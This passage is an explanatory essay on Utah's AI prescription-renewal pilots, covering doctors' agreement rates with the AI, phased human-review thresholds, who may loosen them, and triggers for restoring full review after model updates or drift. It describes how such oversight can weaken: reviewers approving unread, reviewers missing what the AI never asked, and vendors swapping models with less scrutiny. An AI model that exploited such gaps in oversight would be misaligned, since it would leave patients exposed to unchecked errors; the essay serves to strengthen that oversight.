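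Every renewal carries a doctor's name, including the third-phase renewals that no doctor will read. This looks like a moral crumple zone. Under the agreement, the state will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, but patients can still sue.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned of only after the state had agreed to it. They argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), reasoning that the pilot was already operating safely because a doctor reviewed every decision. Green distrusts this assurance, and the officials gave no figure for how many unsafe renewals those doctors catch.

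TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result. So in about six or seven of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed a prescription that a doctor was not yet ready to renew. The State of Utah judged the risk in these disagreements to be generally mild, and found that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

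Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and that the sample was small. The state has since started an independent review.

### When is the record good enough?

Doctronic's agreement lists the doctors' agreement rate as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Later pilots in Utah have pass marks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes those for Legion Health, which also renews prescriptions. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describe the conditions for Nolla Health, whose AI writes new prescriptions for acne creams and gels.

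| | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Review before delivery | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Later review | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement needed to advance | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed "hard stops" |

A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that requires referring the patient to a doctor. Doctronic's 91% would fail both companies' tests, although the pilots may count disagreements differently.

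Pass marks based on agreement rates are an improvement, but doctors who approve everything unread raise those rates and help the AI qualify for lighter review. Doctronic's reviewers also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could miss a new medicine it had not asked about. The state could improve the test by adding invented patients who should not receive a renewal and having doctors decide some real cases before they see the AI's recommendation.

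The numbers are also small. If 250 renewals caused no serious harm, the true rate of such harm could still be as high as 1.2%, or one patient in 83, even if someone would have noticed every case.

### Who can change the thresholds?

Doctronic cannot reduce its own level of review. Under the agreement, the director of the state's AI office can amend the phases in writing after consulting the licensing division. He does not need the consent of the medical board, which has only an advisory role.

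So far the office has used this power to make the rules stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Doctronic could originally move to the next stage after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medications needs its own 250, and the office must still approve the move. The original list had 192 drugs (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026), so 250 prescriptions would have averaged fewer than two per drug. A good record on allergy tablets could have ended advance review for blood thinners. The office also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

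A future director could use the same power to lower the thresholds. But the medical board has gained some influence since its letter. It now has a working group that discusses new pilots with the office, and HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

### When should full review return?

A good record may not hold after the system changes. In its proposal, Doctronic expects regular updates to the AI, but it bases the review phases on the number of patients, not the version of the model. If the company replaced the model after the first 1,250 patients, doctors could review as few as 5% of the new model's renewals from the first day, unless the office stepped in. Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted by TechTarget, warns that once a tool is in use, its vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than the tool faced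 at the start.

The state has set a clearer trigger for returning to full review at Nolla and at Expect Fitness, a physical therapy pilot. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, they must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every case. The rule is sensible, but it takes effect only after something has gone wrong, whereas an operator usually knows in advance when it will change the model.

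Full review should resume when the assistant gets a new model version, a new group of users or a new kind of advice to give. After a small change to its instructions, rerunning a fixed set of test questions may be enough.

Full review of a new model need not take long. The service with 100,000 messages a day could give the new model to a few users and keep everyone else on the old one. If reviewers who catch 60% of errors check the new model's first 500 messages before delivery and find nothing wrong, the upper limit on its error rate is 1%. At 30 seconds per message, the review takes about four hours.

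Performance can also get worse without any planned change, such as when court fees rise and the assistant keeps quoting the old ones. The daily random sample can reveal this if the operator decides beforehand how many errors are too many. With the figures above, reviewers would find six errors in 1,000 messages on an average day. They would find 15 or more by chance only about once in two years, so 15 would be a good reason to return to full review. A threshold of nine would be too low, because reviewers would reach it by chance about once a week.
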